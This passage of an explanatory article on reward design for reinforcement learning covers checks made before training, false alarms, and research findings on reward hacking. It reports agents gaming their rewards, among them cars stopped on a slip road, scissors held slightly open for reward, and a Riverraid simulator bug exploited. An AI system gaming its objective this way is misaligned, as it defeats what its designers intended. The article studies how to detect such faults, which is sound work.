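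Measuring distance to a reference reward doesn't help when the faulty function is itself the reference, as in HumanoidBench. The check is more promising for the bicycle and the soccer player, because their designers could have compared the full reward with a plain one for arriving or scoring. A progress bonus that isn't potential-based would have a positive distance from the plain reward if the sample included enough retreats and arrivals. However, the same comparison would give a positive distance for every version of the brick reward, including the one that worked. Assistax has a separate human preference reward, on which the policy that pressed too hard did poorly. Comparing the task reward with it might have revealed the problem if the sample had included hard presses.

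TAC could have revealed seven of the faults, but only if the sample for each had included the bad behaviour. It would have missed the brick that was held but not stacked, because the person and the reward function agree that stacking is better. It would also have missed the force on the patient's arm, because people judging from video can't see force.

### A fault from outside the set

Knox and colleagues' review contains one fault that an agent did learn, in the racing car that always kept to the centre of the track. It offers a small extra trial of the generic tests. One version of the published reward was

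r = v(cos α − d),

where v is the car's speed along the lane, α is the angle between the car and the lane, and d is the distance from the centre. When the car points along the lane, this becomes v(1 − d). As with the simplest version of this reward, speed makes no difference to the undiscounted return for a lap, which is proportional to the lap's length times (1 − d).

If d is in metres, a car that averages half a metre from the centre earns half as much as one that stays in the middle, and no gain in speed can make up for that. In the minimum-effort test, a slow drive along the centre line therefore scores higher than a fast lap on a better racing line, so the reward function fails the test before training.

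Another version in the racing paper ignores d until the car is more than half the road's width from the centre. This removes the penalty for using the whole track, but the slow lap now ties with the fast one, so the reward function would still fail without discounting.

### False alarms

A check's record on reward functions that worked also matters, because a check that rejected every function would catch all nine faults and be useless. In Knox and colleagues' calculation, seven of the nine driving rewards ranked a crash above staying parked. The research groups behind five of those seven told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted the reward until the trained agent drove satisfactorily. The two functions that passed the crash test had been tuned the same way. The crash test therefore failed to predict whether the designers would be satisfied with the trained car for at least five of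 the seven functions it rejected.

The roundabout reward shows how a car can learn to avoid crashes from a function that fails the test. The car earns about 4.9 per step for driving, and a collision costs 11, including 1 for leaving the lane. But a collision also ends the episode, so the car loses everything it would have earned on the rest of the route:

| Place of the crash | Lost driving reward | Penalties | Total cost |
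|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,225 | 11 | 1,236 |
| Halfway | 612.5 | 11 | 623.5 |
| 5 metres before the destination | 49 | 11 | 60 |

Halfway along the route, the penalties account for less than 2 percent of the reward the car loses by crashing. The rest is reward it would have earned by continuing to drive. An agent that can usually complete the route therefore has good reason to avoid collisions, so its designers may never notice how small the penalties are.

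The table also shows that the fault could matter near the destination. The reward function deducts 1 for each second the car waits. To avoid a ten-second wait, the car would take a collision risk of up to 10/1,236, or about 0.8 percent, at the start of the route, and up to 10/60, or about 17 percent, five metres before the destination. Few pedestrians would agree to the higher risk just because the car has nearly arrived. These figures leave out discounting and assume there is enough time left to finish.

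Whether the crash test raised a false alarm therefore depends on what the designer wanted to learn from it. The test correctly identified a penalty that was far too small, but it did not predict poor driving in the simulator. The designers' satisfaction is also a weak standard, because they judged the cars with the same algorithms and in the same conditions they had used to tune the reward.

The other checks also raise false alarms. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers used shaping, so a trace table would have flagged all 13, whether or not the shaping did any harm. Checking the distance to a reference reward would have been even stricter. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards written by a language model were on average 0.3 to 0.45 from the hand-written ones on the simpler simulated bodies, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. On individual tasks, the correlation between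 this distance and the agents' scores ranged from -0.4 to 0.4, so on some tasks rewards further from the reference tended to produce better agents.

The generic tests do better on the one working reward examined here, the final version of the brick reward. An arm that holds the brick beside its place on the stack earns at most 0.5 per step. Even if it earned that from the moment of lifting, its return would be 52.5, compared with at least 65 for stacking. The wrong-direction test's warning about the Jetbot might be a false alarm, because the owner of a small wheeled robot may want it to reverse, but the owner can settle that by answering one question.

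False alarms do more harm when the designer responds by simply raising a penalty. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), researchers trained a simulated car to turn across traffic and to merge. The agent controlled only the car's acceleration, and the other vehicles followed fixed rules. The researchers first tried to make the car safer by scaling up the collision penalty, to −1,000 for example. The resulting policies were too cautious and often did not attempt the manoeuvre at all.

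## What can checks before training not establish?

A reward function that passes every check can still fail in three ways. A capable agent may find behaviour that nobody thought to test. The reward may rank behaviour correctly but give an agent too little to learn from. The simulator, or the environment where the agent is eventually used, may differ from what the designers expected.

### Faults that appear only in capable agents

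In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the same faulty reward affects weaker and stronger agents. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a motorway, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them with a reference reward. They made the agents more capable mainly by using larger neural networks.

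| Task | Fault in the training reward | Reference score fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
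| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In the merging task, small networks learned to join the motorway by slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast. Suppose 19 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road each have 1 km to go. If the car merges, the others slow to 20 metres per second and it averages 15, so the average speed is 19.75 and the average trip takes 51 seconds. If it waits, the others drive at 25 and the average speed rises to 23.75, because one stopped car can lower the average by only a twentieth. But after five minutes of waiting, the average trip time has reached 53 seconds, and it keeps growing for as long as the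 car waits.

The idle test would probably have caught this fault, because parking the car on the slip road raises the reward. The pandemic fault is harder to anticipate, because no generic test includes a lockdown that comes too soon for voters to accept. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before the public could see signs of infection, and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low.

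A correlation between the two rewards would not have given much warning either. Pan and colleagues compared them over 30 trajectories from each agent, once early in training and once when the agent's training reward was highest. The correlation was usually positive, even where the reference score later fell.

The researchers planted these faults, so five out of nine is not a failure rate. The insulin case also depends on whose interests count. Pan and colleagues used the cost of treatment as the reference. Their larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later used the same simulator, but with patients' health as the reference and an emphasis on cost as the fault.

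### When improving one reward can never harm another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when it is safe to train on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the one people want. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under one function while lowering it under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. One proxy reward gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms. Another gives 1 each for a clean attic and a clean bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen. The last policy in this table, which is not in their example, involves chance.

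| Policy | Owner's reward | Attic proxy | Attic and bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, and clean the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two policies show that the attic proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. The attic and bedroom proxy never reverses the owner's order as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If the robot can also decide by coin toss, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks the coin toss above cleaning the kitchen and the owner does not.

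The theorem generalises this result to any set of policies that contains some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two reward functions use different weights, some small adjustment will raise one return and lower the other. In the house, cleaning the attic 10 percentage points less often and the kitchen 20 points more often raises the owner's return by 0.1 and lowers the proxy's by 0.1.

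Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state, doesn't help because both sets still contain small adjustments of this kind.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that some unhackable proxy always differs from the reference in a meaningful way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, because the theorem fails for a list of exactly two policies. If the reference ranks one of the two higher, a proxy can only give the same ranking, reverse it or rank them equally, so no useful proxy can differ from the reference.

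Even for longer lists, the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists. The designer's proxy may still be hackable. The attic proxy is hackable even though the robot has only eight combinations of rooms to choose from.

However, the definition is very strict. It includes reversals with tiny differences in value, and reversals involving behaviour that people would love but that the proxy ranks low, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. A designer therefore can't expect to remove every reversal, but can still look for the large ones. Bounds on worst-case regret, such as those behind the STARC metrics, address this more practical goal.

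### Rewards that teach an agent nothing

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of failure in rewards written by a language model. The rewards were for 20 tasks in which simulated robot hands manipulate objects, and came from Eureka and from URDP, a later method that also tunes the weights of the reward terms.

| Method | Failure to learn | Specification gaming |
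|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In one case, an agent failed to learn to lift a pot with two hands. The language model had added a reward for the pot's speed at each moment, and Yang and colleagues say this term made the learning signal so noisy that training collapsed. In a case of specification gaming, the agent was supposed to open a pair of scissors with the hands, but it held the scissors slightly open and kept collecting reward.

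Failures to learn were at least twice as common as gaming with either method, so a team that looks only for loopholes may miss the more frequent problem. Yang and colleagues counted a failure to learn whenever both the return and the success rate stayed close to zero, whether or not the reward ranked trajectories correctly, so the 21.2 percent doesn't measure how often agents learn nothing from a well-aligned reward. The plain reward for stacked bricks is a clearer case of an aligned reward from which an agent learned nothing until Popov and colleagues changed where the episodes started.

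A good ranking score also doesn't show that an agent can learn from a reward. Yang and colleagues recorded people steering a real robot through 25 successes and 25 failures at each of three tasks, which gives 625 success-failure pairs per task. Rewards that a language model wrote unaided gave the success a higher average reward in about 54 percent of pairs, little better than chance. The researchers' method first shows the model which reward terms affected success in other tasks, and the resulting rewards ordered about 96 percent of pairs correctly. No agent was trained on the real robot, so the test measured only how well the rewards ranked these recordings.

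With little compute, the designer can look for signs of trouble by running the untrained agent and checking whether the reward ever varies. If random movement succeeds once in 10,000 episodes, a run of 1,000 episodes has less than a 10 percent chance of containing even one success, and an agent with only that reward would have almost nothing to learn from. This check would not have caught the problem with the pot's speed term, which varied all the time without guiding the agent towards a lift.

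### Comparing rewards by short trial runs

Training briefly on each candidate reward is the obvious way to test whether an agent can learn from it. Wu and colleagues also examined when the results of such trials become repeatable, using a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. They compared three candidate rewards at four points in the agent's training, in trials of 50 to 400 steps, and repeated each comparison. They considered a result informative if the same candidate won at least 75 percent of the repeats by a clear margin.

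The table shows the most frequent winner, with the candidates labelled A, B and C. Bold marks the informative results.

| Training steps before the trial | 50-step trial | 100-step trial | 200-step trial | 400-step trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | B | C | **C** | **C** |
| 1,500 | **B** | **B** | C | **C** |
| 2,000 | B | B | C | C |

No comparison was informative at 500 steps. Comparisons first became informative at 1,000 steps in the longer trials and at 1,500 in the shorter ones. This supports the researchers' conclusion that an agent needs some skill before a comparison is informative.

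The table also shows that at 1,500 steps, B reliably won in short trials and C reliably won in the longest ones, so a repeatable winner isn't necessarily the right one. At 2,000 steps, the results no longer met the standard, so a designer can't wait for a certain amount of training and then trust the answer.

Judging each reward separately can also mislead. Agents trained from the start on the reward closest to the task reached an average peak success score of 0.21 and ended at 0.02. After a short warm-up on a reward with more intermediate hints, agents peaked at 0.39 and ended at 0.16. Each average covers only eight runs, and the difference in peaks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). If the effect is real, though, the best training plan needs both rewards.

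Trials also require a lot of extra training. Comparing three rewards for 400 steps each takes 1,200 steps, more than the agent had received at the first informative checkpoint. When Wu and colleagues used the same amount of extra training on the task reward alone, the peak score rose from 0.21 to 0.34, but the final score stayed at 0.02. On a cube-stacking task, every method failed, so the trials could not rank the rewards.

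Short trials are even less reliable for finding loopholes. Pan and colleagues trained agents in Riverraid with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The training and reference scores rose together at first, but the reference score fell with more training. Anyone who stopped the trial during the first phase would have approved the reward. Trials that use a small network to save money could also miss the flaw in the traffic reward, because cars controlled by small networks merged as intended.

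### Faults in the simulator

Some Riverraid agents rewarded for surviving without shooting found a bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level. The game continued, so the agents earned a high reward without flying. A reviewer could have studied the reward formula carefully without finding this bug, because it was in the simulator.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes this problem by calling a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment, under the same reward. Its theorem resembles the one about reward functions. If a set of policies includes small adjustments of action probabilities, any simulator that doesn't reproduce the real ranking exactly is exploitable, unless one of the two environments gives every policy the same value. For finite sets of policies, the result is worse than for rewards,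 because some sets allow no useful exception.

The paper also calculates how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large reversals. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the simulator's largest error in the probability of what happens next, over all states and actions. A reversal is larger than ε if each environment prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Reversals of that size are impossible if

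1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The left side, which is also the highest possible return, is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 then allows an error of at most 1.2 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest return is 100, and ruling out reversals larger than 10, the same share of the maximum, allows an error of at most 0.11 percentage points. Small errors therefore matter much more when an agent plans far ahead.

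These figures describe the worst case, and most simulators with larger errors will do less harm. But δ is the largest error anywhere, so a single exploitable bug can make it 1, even in a simulator that predicts almost every step correctly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula then rules out only reversals larger than 99 out of 100.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The environment can also change after the designer has finished the reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalize because she never thought of it.

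The method starts from the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. If v is the reward the designer really wants and w is the one she writes, then

P(w given v) ∝ exp(β × U),

where U is the expected value, judged by v, of the behaviour that w produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. With Bayes' rule, the robot can work backwards from the written reward to a range of rewards that the designer may have wanted.

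Suppose the true value of a lava cell could be −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely beforehand. The training maps contain no lava, so all three values would have led to the same behaviour there, and the written reward gives no reason to favour any of them. The robot must now choose between a route through two lava cells and a detour whose reward is 3 lower before counting lava. It plans for the worst of the three values, which would give the two lava cells a total of −20, so it takes the detour.

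Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain type, it reliably avoided lava using the method, while a robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings for lava, as the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

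In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and no indicator for lava. The method still worked well when the reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. It did considerably worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the label could hide that lava was something new.

The experiments used no human designers. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires solving many planning problems. A robot that plans for the worst case whenever it meets something unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that asking the designer would often be better.

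Designers can apply the underlying idea without the algorithm by recording whether each feature in a reward function varied across the trajectories that stakeholders compared. If every test drive took place on dry roads, stakeholders' approval is no evidence about any term that matters only on ice. The operator can also use this record to see which new conditions call for another review.

### Searching for high returns with a planner

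A planner can search for behaviour missing from a tester's list before any agent has trained. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator, keeps those with the highest returns and varies them to find better ones. People then watch the best few. No one has to predict what might go wrong, and the search could have found the stopped plane in Riverraid as easily as a loophole in the formula.

In small grids, exact calculation can replace the search, as when Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward in Hungry Thirsty. In larger tasks, the search covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Riverraid has 18 possible actions at each step, so there are about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 actions. In the version of the traffic task that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a trajectory has 300 steps with ten accelerations each, or 3,000 numbers to choose.

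There is little direct evidence on how many loopholes such a search finds. The traffic results suggest that a planner weaker than the eventual agent will miss some, so a search that finds none does not prove that a reward is safe. If the search does find a loophole, stakeholders have a concrete trajectory to judge, and the designer can add it to the acceptance tests.

### Training in stages

A more thorough approach is to stop training at intervals, add the agent's trajectories to the tests and rerun the tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a version of this on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, plus a grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward, with a penalty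 for changing the reward where it already matched the person's judgment.

The repaired rewards produced better agents than the reference policies in all four tasks. The method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone. But the preferences came from the known correct reward rather than from people, and each result averages only three runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors and that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do. The guarantee against hacking applies only to those two policies. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so the agent had moved on to behaviour the comparisons did not cover.

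The correction is a neural network, so stakeholders can no longer read the whole reward or trace its terms. A designer can avoid this by changing the formula by hand after each failed test, but then has to guard against overfitting the reward to one learning algorithm.

The interval between stages also matters, since a sudden drop can fall between two tests. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far their actions differed from a trusted policy's. They tested three detectors on five of the faulty rewards. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one reward, where guessing would score 50 percent. People therefore still need to watch the agent at every stage. They also need to repeat the tests under real conditions before the agent leaves the simulator, because the earlier stages all share the simulator's faults.
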